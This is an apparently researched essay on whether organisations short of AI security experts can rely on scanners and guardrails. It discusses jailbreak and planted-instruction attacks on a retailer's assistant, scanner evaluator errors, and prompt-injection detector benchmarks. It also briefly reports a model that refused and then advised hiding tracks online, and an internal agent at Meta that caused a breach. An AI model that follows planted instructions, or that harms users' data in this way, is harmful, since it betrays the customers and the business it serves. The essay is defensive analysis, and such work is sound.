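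AI security doesn't yet have clear boundaries as a profession. In October 2026, ISC2 set up a coalition to map the future of AI security careers (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*). Until employers agree on what these specialists do, estimates of the shortage will depend heavily on whose definition is used.

The retailer could also use an outside expert instead of hiring one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Cyber Security Sectoral Analysis 2026* (2026) counts 2,603 British firms selling security products or services, up 20 percent in a year, though part of the increase came from better methods of finding them. Its foreword mentions rapid growth among firms that secure AI systems. But employment in the sector rose by only 3 percent, so this larger group of suppliers is competing for almost the same number of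 workers.

### A defender's week

Published attack counts allow an estimate of how much work keeping up would take. In the first 100 days of 2026, the papers that Iyer and colleagues analysed came out at about 18 a week and introduced about 25 attacks a week. Suppose one person at the retailer tries to follow this research and tests the assistant against every new attack that might work on it.

The table assumes that a quarter of the new attacks, or about six a week, are relevant to the assistant, and that one of the six succeeds. The time for each task is also assumed. In the automated version, a system like Jailbreak Foundry writes the tests and the defender reads only the papers that seem relevant.

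| Weekly task | Mostly by hand | With automated help |
|---|---|---|
| Skim 18 papers | 3 hours (10 minutes each) | 1.5 hours (5 minutes each) |
| Read the most relevant papers closely | 9 hours (9 papers) | 5 hours (5 papers) |
| Write or check tests for 6 attacks | 18 hours (3 hours each) | 3 hours (30 minutes each) |
| Run the tests and judge the replies | 6 hours (1 hour each) | 3 hours (30 minutes each) |
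| Repair one weakness and test again | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 16.5 hours |

Working by hand would take the defender a full working week, not counting time spent dealing with suspicious customers. Automation would reduce this to about two days a week. The workload depends heavily on how many attacks are relevant. If only one a week were, the manual work would fall to about 17 hours, most of it reading, and if half were, it would rise to nearly 70 hours.

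The estimate may be too low because the counts are incomplete. It may also be too high, because if most new attacks recombine old techniques, the defender could test only a sample each week and miss little.

Even the lower total is more than many teams could spare. According to the UK government report, the typical British firm that sells cybersecurity has only three or four people in security roles, so one person reading attack papers full-time would take up at least a quarter of the team. Respondents to ISC2's 2025 study had all of cybersecurity to follow, not just attacks on language models. Of these, 28 percent said they didn't have enough time to stay current on security issues, and 48 percent felt exhausted from trying to keep up with threats and new technology.

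Toolmakers or model providers could take over most of the reading and test writing, but running the tests on the retailer's own assistant, judging the replies and making repairs would still take 7 to 10 hours a week. Someone who had already removed the assistant's ability to send email could also ignore many of the new attacks.

### What deployers do instead

Few organisations respond to a skills shortage by hiring outside specialists. In ISC2's 2025 study, 28 percent gave staff time at work for professional development, 25 percent turned to AI and automation, and 22 percent trained employees from outside the security team. About a fifth outsourced work, and 17 percent brought in temporary contractors.

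Businesses that outsource security still have to judge the supplier. In the British survey, 23 percent of those that outsourced lacked confidence that they could tell whether a supplier was good value. The retailer would find this especially hard with guardrails, because fixed tests of them can be misleading.

Most organisations secure AI systems with what they already have. Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals. They most often used general-purpose security tools and processes, followed by features that AI and cloud providers build into their services, and then controls developed in-house. Products made specifically for AI security came last. Pentera's survey had similar results, as 75 percent relied on older security controls and 11 percent had tools designed for AI.

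Most AI systems may be better defended than toolmakers might claim, because a company's existing login and email systems can enforce many of the limits on what an assistant may open and whom it may write to. In O'Reilly's survey, the most common worry about agents was that they had too many permissions or no clear owner, and a conventional security team knows how to deal with both.

But teams may not extend these controls to the parts of an agent that need them. Zeltser found that dedicated controls were least common for the software connecting a model to its tools, the data flowing through the agent, and the credentials it uses. Respondents worried most about the data and the credentials. For the retailer, the data includes the planted lamp review, and the credentials give access to the order database.

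### Delayed or unprotected

Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) has some evidence on whether organisations without enough experts hold off on deploying generative AI or deploy it unprotected. Lakera sells guardrails, and it recruited respondents from its own network, industry mailing lists and the players of Gandalf, its online game about tricking a language model. It received 183 usable responses and warns that the sample may overrepresent early adopters and people who already care about security.

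Among the organisations in this survey, 45 percent were already implementing generative AI, 35 percent were exploring it and 20 percent were planning it. Talent shortages were the most common obstacle to securing it, cited by 39 percent, up from about 25 percent in 2024. Respondents could choose several obstacles, so those 39 percent did not necessarily consider talent their biggest problem. Only 4 percent gave their security the highest confidence rating. The 5 percent figure in some reports comes from Lakera's 2024 survey of about 1,000 people.

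A lack of security experts doesn't seem to be the main reason for holding back. Among organisations still planning, the most common problem was an unclear business case, and among those exploring, it was a lack of education and awareness. That lack may include some missing security knowledge, but it could equally mean that managers didn't understand what the technology was for.

Other surveys do report delays. In SANS Institute's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), 57 percent of organisations said skills gaps had delayed projects, and 42 percent said the gaps had prevented them from adopting new technology. The question covered cybersecurity in general, so the delayed projects may not have involved AI. Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026) reports on an AI-specific survey by NetFoundry, which sells secure network access. The survey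 found that changes to firewalls and access rules added an average of eight days to AI deployments. Respondents mostly blamed security reviews, compliance checks and coordination between teams. An expert might finish a review faster, but might also find a problem that justifies extending it.

Eight days is not much of a reason to abandon an assistant. But these surveys could easily miss the organisations that gave up, because a company that shelved its only AI project is unlikely to employ people who work on AI security.

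There is more evidence of organisations going ahead unprepared. Only 15 percent of Lakera's respondents considered themselves well prepared for new threats, but three times as many were already implementing generative AI. In ISC2's 2025 study, 21 percent blamed their skills shortage partly on IT departments adopting technology before the organisation had the skills to secure it. On this evidence, the retailer is more likely to launch its assistant with weak protection than to wait for an expert.

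### What counts as an incident

How much harm this causes is less clear. In Lakera's survey, 15 percent of respondents had had a security incident involving generative AI in the past year, up from about 9 percent in 2024. *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues* (Hale, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organisations had experienced "an AI security incident or vulnerability".

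Much of the difference probably comes from counting vulnerabilities. The cloud security company Orca found that 81.2 percent of companies running AI software packages had at least one known vulnerability in them, according to Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026). Under the broader definition, a company with an outdated software library counts the same as one whose AI assistant emailed its customer list to an attacker.

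ISC2's figures have a different problem because they combine attacks on people with attacks on AI systems. Among respondents at small organisations, 70 percent had experienced an AI-related security event in the past year, compared with 52 percent at the largest. The most common event was a scam that criminals had improved with AI. Only 11 percent of all respondents had encountered poisoned data, and only 9 percent the theft of a model. Lakera, by contrast, found that large companies had more incidents than small ones, possibly because it asked about attacks on generative AI and large companies had more of it running.

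Tracing incidents to missing expertise is harder still. The 27 percent of organisations in the SANS survey that blamed breaches on skills gaps may not have meant breaches of AI systems. When presenting the results, Lee mentioned two incidents that did involve AI. An internal agent at Meta triggered a data breach, and a Codeway app exposed 300 million private messages. Lee used them to argue that companies need to put their AI policies into practice. Meta employs more AI experts than almost any other company, so its breach is a poor example of the effects of a shortage.

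According to Cisco, IBM's 2025 study of data breaches found that 97 percent of organisations that had suffered an AI-related security incident lacked basic controls on access to AI. This fits the argument for limiting what a system can reach. But if 97 percent of organisations without an incident also lacked these controls, the lack of controls wouldn't explain why some organisations were attacked successfully and others weren't. Setting up access controls is ordinary security work, which many people can do without knowing how to jailbreak a model.

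### Other explanations for weak defences

Respondents to these surveys were explaining their own organisations' failings, and it is easier to blame a shortage of experts than to admit that the company launched too soon or refused to pay. Many of the surveys also come from companies that sell a remedy.

Haste, rather than a shortage of experts, could plausibly explain poor AI security. Orca, which blames speed for neglected security, found that 99.9 percent of alerts about AI vulnerabilities with an available fix remained open. That percentage may make companies look more careless than they are, since it counts alerts, and many could concern minor or duplicate flaws. But installing an update rarely requires an AI expert, so hiring a jailbreak specialist wouldn't help a company that leaves available updates uninstalled. Companies are also slow to repair ordinary software, taking a median of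 43 days to patch flaws that criminals are known to exploit.

One of Lakera's respondents said, "We rushed adoption without skilled staff". Haste and a lack of skilled staff are hard to separate as causes because a company in a hurry is less likely to wait for a suitable candidate. Lakera reports that preparedness dropped sharply where talent shortages coincided with difficulty connecting AI to older systems. But only about 19 of its 183 respondents would have had both problems if the two were independent, and respondents rated their own preparedness.

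In Zeltser's survey, one in eight organisations had made no one accountable for AI security decisions. Respondents at these organisations were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any part of their AI systems as those whose security chief was accountable. The first group was small, and companies that assign responsibility may be better run in other ways. But putting a named manager in charge costs far less than hiring a specialist, so the retailer could try it first.

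A lack of expertise probably contributes to all this. A manager who had seen a planted instruction succeed would be more likely to delay a launch, ask for money or insist that somebody take charge. But the surveys can't show how much safer the average deployer would be if it had an expert and nothing else changed.

### Giving some deployers an expert

A randomised trial could measure the difference an expert makes. Researchers would recruit, say, 200 organisations about to launch an assistant with access to customer data, and randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would have an AI security expert for a month before launch. The second would delay launch by a month without an expert, the third would get the cost of the expert in cash to spend on security, and the fourth would go ahead as planned. Six months later, the same red team would attack every assistant without knowing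 its group, and record what it could steal or change. The researchers would also record which assistants had launched and how well they served honest customers.

If the organisations with an expert did much better than those with only an extra month or extra money, the shortage of experts would be a cause of weak defences. If the extra month helped nearly as much, haste would be the bigger problem, and training more experts would achieve little unless companies also gave them time to work.

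A cheaper study could follow companies that had advertised for their first AI security specialist, comparing those that filled the post within weeks with those still looking after six months. All of them would have wanted an expert and set aside a salary, which removes two of the main differences between companies with experts and companies without. The comparison would still be imperfect, because good candidates may avoid badly run companies. Testing both groups' AI assistants before the search began would help to show whether the companies that struggled to hire were already less secure.

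## Whether non-experts can rely on scanners and guardrails

If the furniture retailer can't find an expert, its IT manager may install a scanner and a guardrail instead. The scanner will report an attack success rate, and the guardrail will log the messages it blocks. Fujitsu's promise to non-experts holds only if the figures are reasonably accurate or the manager can tell when they aren't.

### How scanners misjudge replies

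Some of the best evidence on scanners' mistakes comes from a 2024 comparison of four free scanners by Fujitsu's own researchers. Brokman and colleagues checked the scanners' verdicts against more than 1,000 replies they had labelled by hand. In the worst case, garak had a 37 percent error rate in detecting successful attacks.

Reliability depended heavily on the kind of attack. Garak was least reliable on prompts that exploit a model's biases about things like ethnicity or religion. On one model, it measured a 23 percent success rate for these attacks, with a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to nearly half. For attacks that use computed strings of characters, the margin never exceeded 0.2 points. A manager who saw only the success rates couldn't tell which were more reliable.

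Some evaluators made errors because they matched text without accounting for its meaning. One treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it counted a reply offering to produce unethical content as a refusal. Another searched for a particular label followed by a colon and missed a successful attack because the model's reply omitted the colon.

Model-based evaluators made stranger mistakes. In one test, the target refused a question, then answered it with advice on hiding one's tracks online. The evaluator identified the advice but rated the whole reply safe because of the refusal. In another, Giskard's software generated its own requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems. When the assistant correctly refused to teach hacking, the evaluator marked the refusal as a failure.

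The IT manager could spot most of these errors by reading the replies, but a scan produces thousands of replies. Other errors take technical knowledge to recognise. For example, CyberSecEval passed, without explanation, a reply containing code meant to keep criminals' control servers hard to find.

Changing the tests is harder than reading them. Extending CyberSecEval takes expertise in both security and AI, because its evaluator detects insecure code using rules that Meta's security experts wrote, and anyone adding a test also has to work out how to prompt a model into producing such code. Giskard requires less expertise because it works from a description of the application, which the retailer's staff could write.

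### Newer tests of evaluators

The scanners have changed since 2024, but a later study found similar problems. In *When Scanners Lie*, another Fujitsu paper, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of garak on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. A language model and garak's default evaluators, most of which still used fixed rules, each judged every reply. Their verdicts differed on more than 5 percent of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of those.

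The team then used another model to judge the results in those 22 categories. It judged garak's defaults right 72 percent of the time and the language model right 89 percent of the time. On requests for malicious software, it judged the defaults right only 21 percent of the time. The judging model could also be wrong, but it agreed with one of the researchers on 93 percent of 200 replies.

Replacing the few worst evaluators raised accuracy to 82 percent for an extra 15 cents a scan, and replacing all of them raised it to 89 percent for about $5. A toolmaker could make this change once for every customer, which supports the case for tools. Until that happens, anyone who uses the scanner's default settings gets wrong verdicts on more than a quarter of the replies in these categories. Both Fujitsu studies tested free scanners, so they don't show how accurate the company's own product is.

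*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated evaluators with human labels on two sets of replies. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the reply answers each. It was 92 percent accurate on one set and 95 percent on the other. JailbreakBench, which uses a model to give a single overall verdict, was 85.5 percent accurate on the set with more ambiguous replies, but 35 percent of the replies it counted as successful attacks had failed. Only 73 of the 330 attacks in that set succeeded, so an evaluator that labelled every attack a failure would still have been 78 percent accurate.

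Evaluators are improving, and buyers can reasonably ask for one that people have checked. Even a perfect evaluator would judge only the attacks the scanner tried.

### What a clean report means

Suppose a scanner sends the retailer's assistant 7,700 prompts and reports that none succeeded. A statistical rule of thumb says that after no successes in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is about 0.04 percent. That would be reassuring if attackers picked their prompts at random from the scanner's list, but the rule gives no information about a message unlike anything on the list.

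It also assumes that the evaluator would detect a successful attack. If the evaluator missed 37 percent of successful attacks, a scan in which exactly one attack succeeded would have a 37 percent chance of reporting none.

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that when an automated attacker finds no flaw, it has often just failed to reach one that exists. The argument concerns flaws in code written by AI, but much of it also applies to an AI assistant. A scanner has limited time and computing power, and it must not disrupt the service, so it can't, for example, issue thousands of real refunds as a test. A thief can spend weeks on the refund system alone. Livshits adds that a later attacker may have a more powerful model than the defender used, so even a thorough scan becomes less reassuring over time.

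If the scanner sends all its attacks through the chat window, it never reaches the planted lamp review, and a result of zero doesn't show what the assistant does with instructions in a review. Toolmakers could make clean reports less misleading by listing the routes that the scanner didn't test.

A report of successful attacks is stronger evidence, because the manager can read each reply and try the attack again. So scanners are better at giving a company reasons to delay a launch than at showing that launching is safe.

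### A thousand blocked customers a day

Guardrails raise a different problem. Nearly everyone who uses the assistant is honest, so most of the requests a guardrail blocks can be harmless. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and the guardrail catches 90 percent of the malicious requests and blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. It stops 90 attacks and misses 10, but it also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 90 of its 1,089 blocks, or about 8 percent, are correct.

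A dashboard that counted every block as an attack would show twelve times the real number of attacks stopped. Spending a minute checking each block by hand would take 18 hours a day, so the manager would probably soon stop reading the log.

Most guardrails that score each message let the deployer choose the threshold above which a message is blocked. The table compares the setting described above with two others. All the figures are invented.

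| Setting | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 70%, blocks 0.1% of harmless requests) | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| Middle (90%, 1%) | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| Strict (97%, 5%) | 97 | 3 | 4,995 | 2% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting blocks about 45 more harmless requests for each extra attack caught, and moving from the middle to the strict setting blocks about 571 more for each. If a blocked request costs the retailer an average of £1 in lost sales and staff time, the middle setting is worthwhile when a missed attack costs more than £45, and the strict one when it costs more than £571. The risk of losing a £20 voucher wouldn't justify either change, but the risk of an attacker taking the customer list would probably justify both.

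Somebody at the retailer has to make this choice, because the guardrail's maker doesn't know how much a blocked customer or a stolen record would cost the business. If nobody does, the guardrail stays on its default setting. The choice requires more knowledge of the business than of AI, but few managers would realise that a slider marked "sensitivity" controls the trade-off between losing customers and having records stolen.

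The calculation also flatters the guardrail by treating each attack as a single attempt.

### What independent tests have measured

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026), a researcher at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, tested a situation close to the retailer's by running 15 detectors of planted instructions on the text that tools return to agents. One set of tasks simulated customer service at a retailer and an airline, with the attacks hidden in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. A second set came from AgentDojo, and a third, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

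The table shows five of the detectors. The second column gives the share of harmless customer service tasks that each would have stopped at its default threshold. For the other columns, Liu set each detector to block 1 percent of harmless text in the relevant test.

| Detector | Harmless customer service tasks stopped | Attacks caught, customer service | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
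|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.6% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (larger version) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 20.9% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 67.7% | 15.2% | 72.2% | 4.0% |
| Protect AI v2 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Horizon-Labs would have been a good choice, at least against these fixed attacks. But a manager who went by BIPIA scores would have chosen PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo at the same false positive rate. At its default setting, PIGuard also blocked a harmless message saying "Password updated." Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, which were very similar to the test material, though they did not include the attacks in Liu's main test. Few non-experts would know to check for this kind of overlap.

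False positives were easier to predict, because detectors that often blocked harmless text in one set of agent tasks usually did so in the other. Liu therefore recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own data and counting how many tasks they would stop. The retailer's manager could do this without training in AI security by running a week of ordinary orders through the guardrail before switching on blocking.

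Older commercial products gave mixed results too. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) tested products available in the summer of 2024 on 500 prompts. Lakera Guard, which the paper rated among the best, caught 50 percent of malicious prompts and blocked 5.7 percent of harmless ones. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 36 percent and blocked 6.6 percent. Rebuff, a free tool, caught 84 percent, but it blocked 68 percent of harmless prompts and averaged 29 seconds per prompt. These figures are probably out of date, and some of the harmless prompts deliberately resembled attacks.

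A guardrail's false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used to test it. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard blocked 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8 percent, while two guardrails that were more permissive blocked 0.06 and 0.17 percent. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used harmless prompts on security-related subjects, chosen to provoke false positives. A detector that did almost perfectly on data like its training examples blocked about a third of them. None of the three detectors the researchers trained could detect attacks well while blocking fewer than a tenth of these prompts, whatever the threshold. A furniture shop gets few questions about security, but customers do ask whether an email about their order is genuine.

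Buyers can't easily compare products using published figures. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) looked at six published defences and found usable false positive rates for only three, each measured under different conditions.

Few figures show how often guardrails err on real customers' messages, which is what the retailer would most like to know. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, explain that this is partly because privacy rules may prevent a company's staff from reading what customers wrote, so they can see what the guardrail decided but not whether it was right. Three open guardrails tested on 13 public collections of prompts blocked 6 to 10 percent of harmless inputs on average and missed 46 to 59 percent of malicious ones.

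The researchers, who work for Microsoft, had a separate model estimate whether each of the guardrail's decisions was correct. If a company wanted to keep errors to 15 percent, the best of these estimates would let it rely on only 38 to 52 percent of the decisions. That could help a manager decide which blocks to question, but it would leave the rest unresolved.

### Mistakes in setting up the tools

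A small installation mistake can make a guardrail that works well in tests unusable. Sheltron, one of Liu's detectors, relies on the developer to label where each piece of text came from. In the customer service tasks, it blocked 4.4 percent of harmless tool outputs when they were labelled correctly and 85.6 percent when they were labelled "other". A developer would at least notice this mistake quickly, because hardly any tasks would finish.

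Missed attacks are harder to notice than false positives. When a guardrail is a general-purpose language model, the deployer can write its prompt. Fomin tested four prompts on the same material and found that the guardrail detected between 11 and 93 percent of planted instructions, depending on the prompt. A developer who wrote the weakest prompt would see few false positives and might conclude that the guardrail was working well. The prompt with the highest detection rate, which told the model to think like a security analyst, also led it to flag 91 percent of the harmless emails in one collection.

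Developers must also decide how much text to send to the guardrail. When Palit and Woods put the application's system prompt in front of each message, Lakera Guard's detection rate rose from 50 to 71 percent, but its false positive rate rose from 5.7 to 14 percent. They found that free tools had outdated instructions and only four of nine commercial suppliers offered a trial. Clear documentation and sensible defaults would prevent many of these problems. A toolmaker that installs the product for its customers has an advantage over one that leaves them to download it.

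### What people do with the results

None of this evidence shows what happens when non-experts use the tools. They might catch the obvious errors and end up much safer, or they might launch because a score reassured them. Researchers do not appear to have published a controlled comparison of non-experts securing an AI system with and without a scanner or guardrail. The closest study is probably *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which tested a red teaming aid on 11 people, but all of them already did red teaming in industry.

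Related work gives some reason to expect false confidence. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked on programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but did much less to make it secure. Many didn't recognise that their finished code was insecure, even though the researchers had told them its security would be assessed.

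Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals using AI. Experts more often broke a task into parts and reviewed the results critically, while novices more often delegated the work, copied the output and checked it only superficially. A manager with no training might likewise accept a scan report after only a superficial check.

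The comparison with coding assistants has limits. A scanner's main job is to point out weaknesses rather than produce code, so it might make its users more cautious. A manager who sees the organisation's own AI assistant give away a customer's address during a scan may take security seriously for the first time.

### An experiment with non-experts

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) compared two tools for explaining flaws in ordinary code. Fourteen of its 24 participants had never used a code scanner. Each person tried both tools on different sets of flaws, and the researchers varied the order. This design works well for comparing explanations, but it would be less suitable for comparing a scanner with no scanner, because people who had seen the scanner's attacks would know what to look for afterwards. Separate groups would be better for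 that comparison.

Researchers could ask 240 developers and administrators with no training in AI security to each secure a copy of the same retail assistant, which would have 12 known weaknesses. Six would be on the list a scanner checks, and six would be specific to the business, such as a login that opens every customer's record. One group would get no tools, a second would get the scanner and a guardrail, and a third would get a short checklist for limiting what the assistant can do. Another 40 specialists would secure the same assistant without any of these aids.

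After two days, each participant would decide whether to launch their assistant and estimate the chance that an attacker could steal customer data from it. A red team would then attack every assistant without knowing who had secured it, and simulated honest customers would show how many ordinary requests each assistant blocked.

Suppose the red team stole data from 80 percent of the assistants secured by unaided non-experts, 50 percent of those secured by non-experts with tools, and 20 percent of those secured by specialists. The tools would have closed half the gap between non-experts and specialists. But if the non-experts using them had estimated the risk of theft at 10 percent, the tools would have left them badly overconfident. That overconfidence could make matters worse overall if many unaided participants had decided not to launch. If the checklist worked as well as the tools, the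 retailer could get the same protection for almost nothing.

### What a tool can take over

A tool can safely do work in which its mistakes do little harm or are easy to correct. People still have to make a related decision for each such task.

| Work a tool can take over | Decision that remains |
|---|---|
| Send thousands of known attacks, and repeat them after every update | Which routes into the assistant the attacks must cover |
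| Sort clear refusals from clear compliance | Which verdicts to check by hand, and whether an ambiguous reply matters |
| Block close copies of known attacks | How many honest customers to turn away for each attack stopped |
| Log blocked messages and raise an alarm | Who responds, and who may switch the assistant off |
| Draft a new guardrail rule | Whether the rule would block ordinary customers |
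| Summarise the results of a scan | Whether to launch, and with access to what |

Good evidence supports using tools for the repetitive part of an attack. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones on most of its challenges, especially those that required systematic searching. People sometimes did better when a challenge required creative reasoning.

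Toolmakers could help managers with most of the decisions in the table by asking about them in plain terms. For example, a manager could enter the cost of a wrongful refund and of a lost sale, and the guardrail could then suggest a threshold and show how many customers that threshold would block.

Deciding which routes to test, however, requires someone who can imagine an attack that the tool doesn't contain. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people in or close to red teaming in China, quotes a participant who wanted automated tools to adapt to new fields but thought that experts in each field would have to write the first examples. The retailer might need such a person for only a few days, before the launch and again whenever it connects the assistant to something new.
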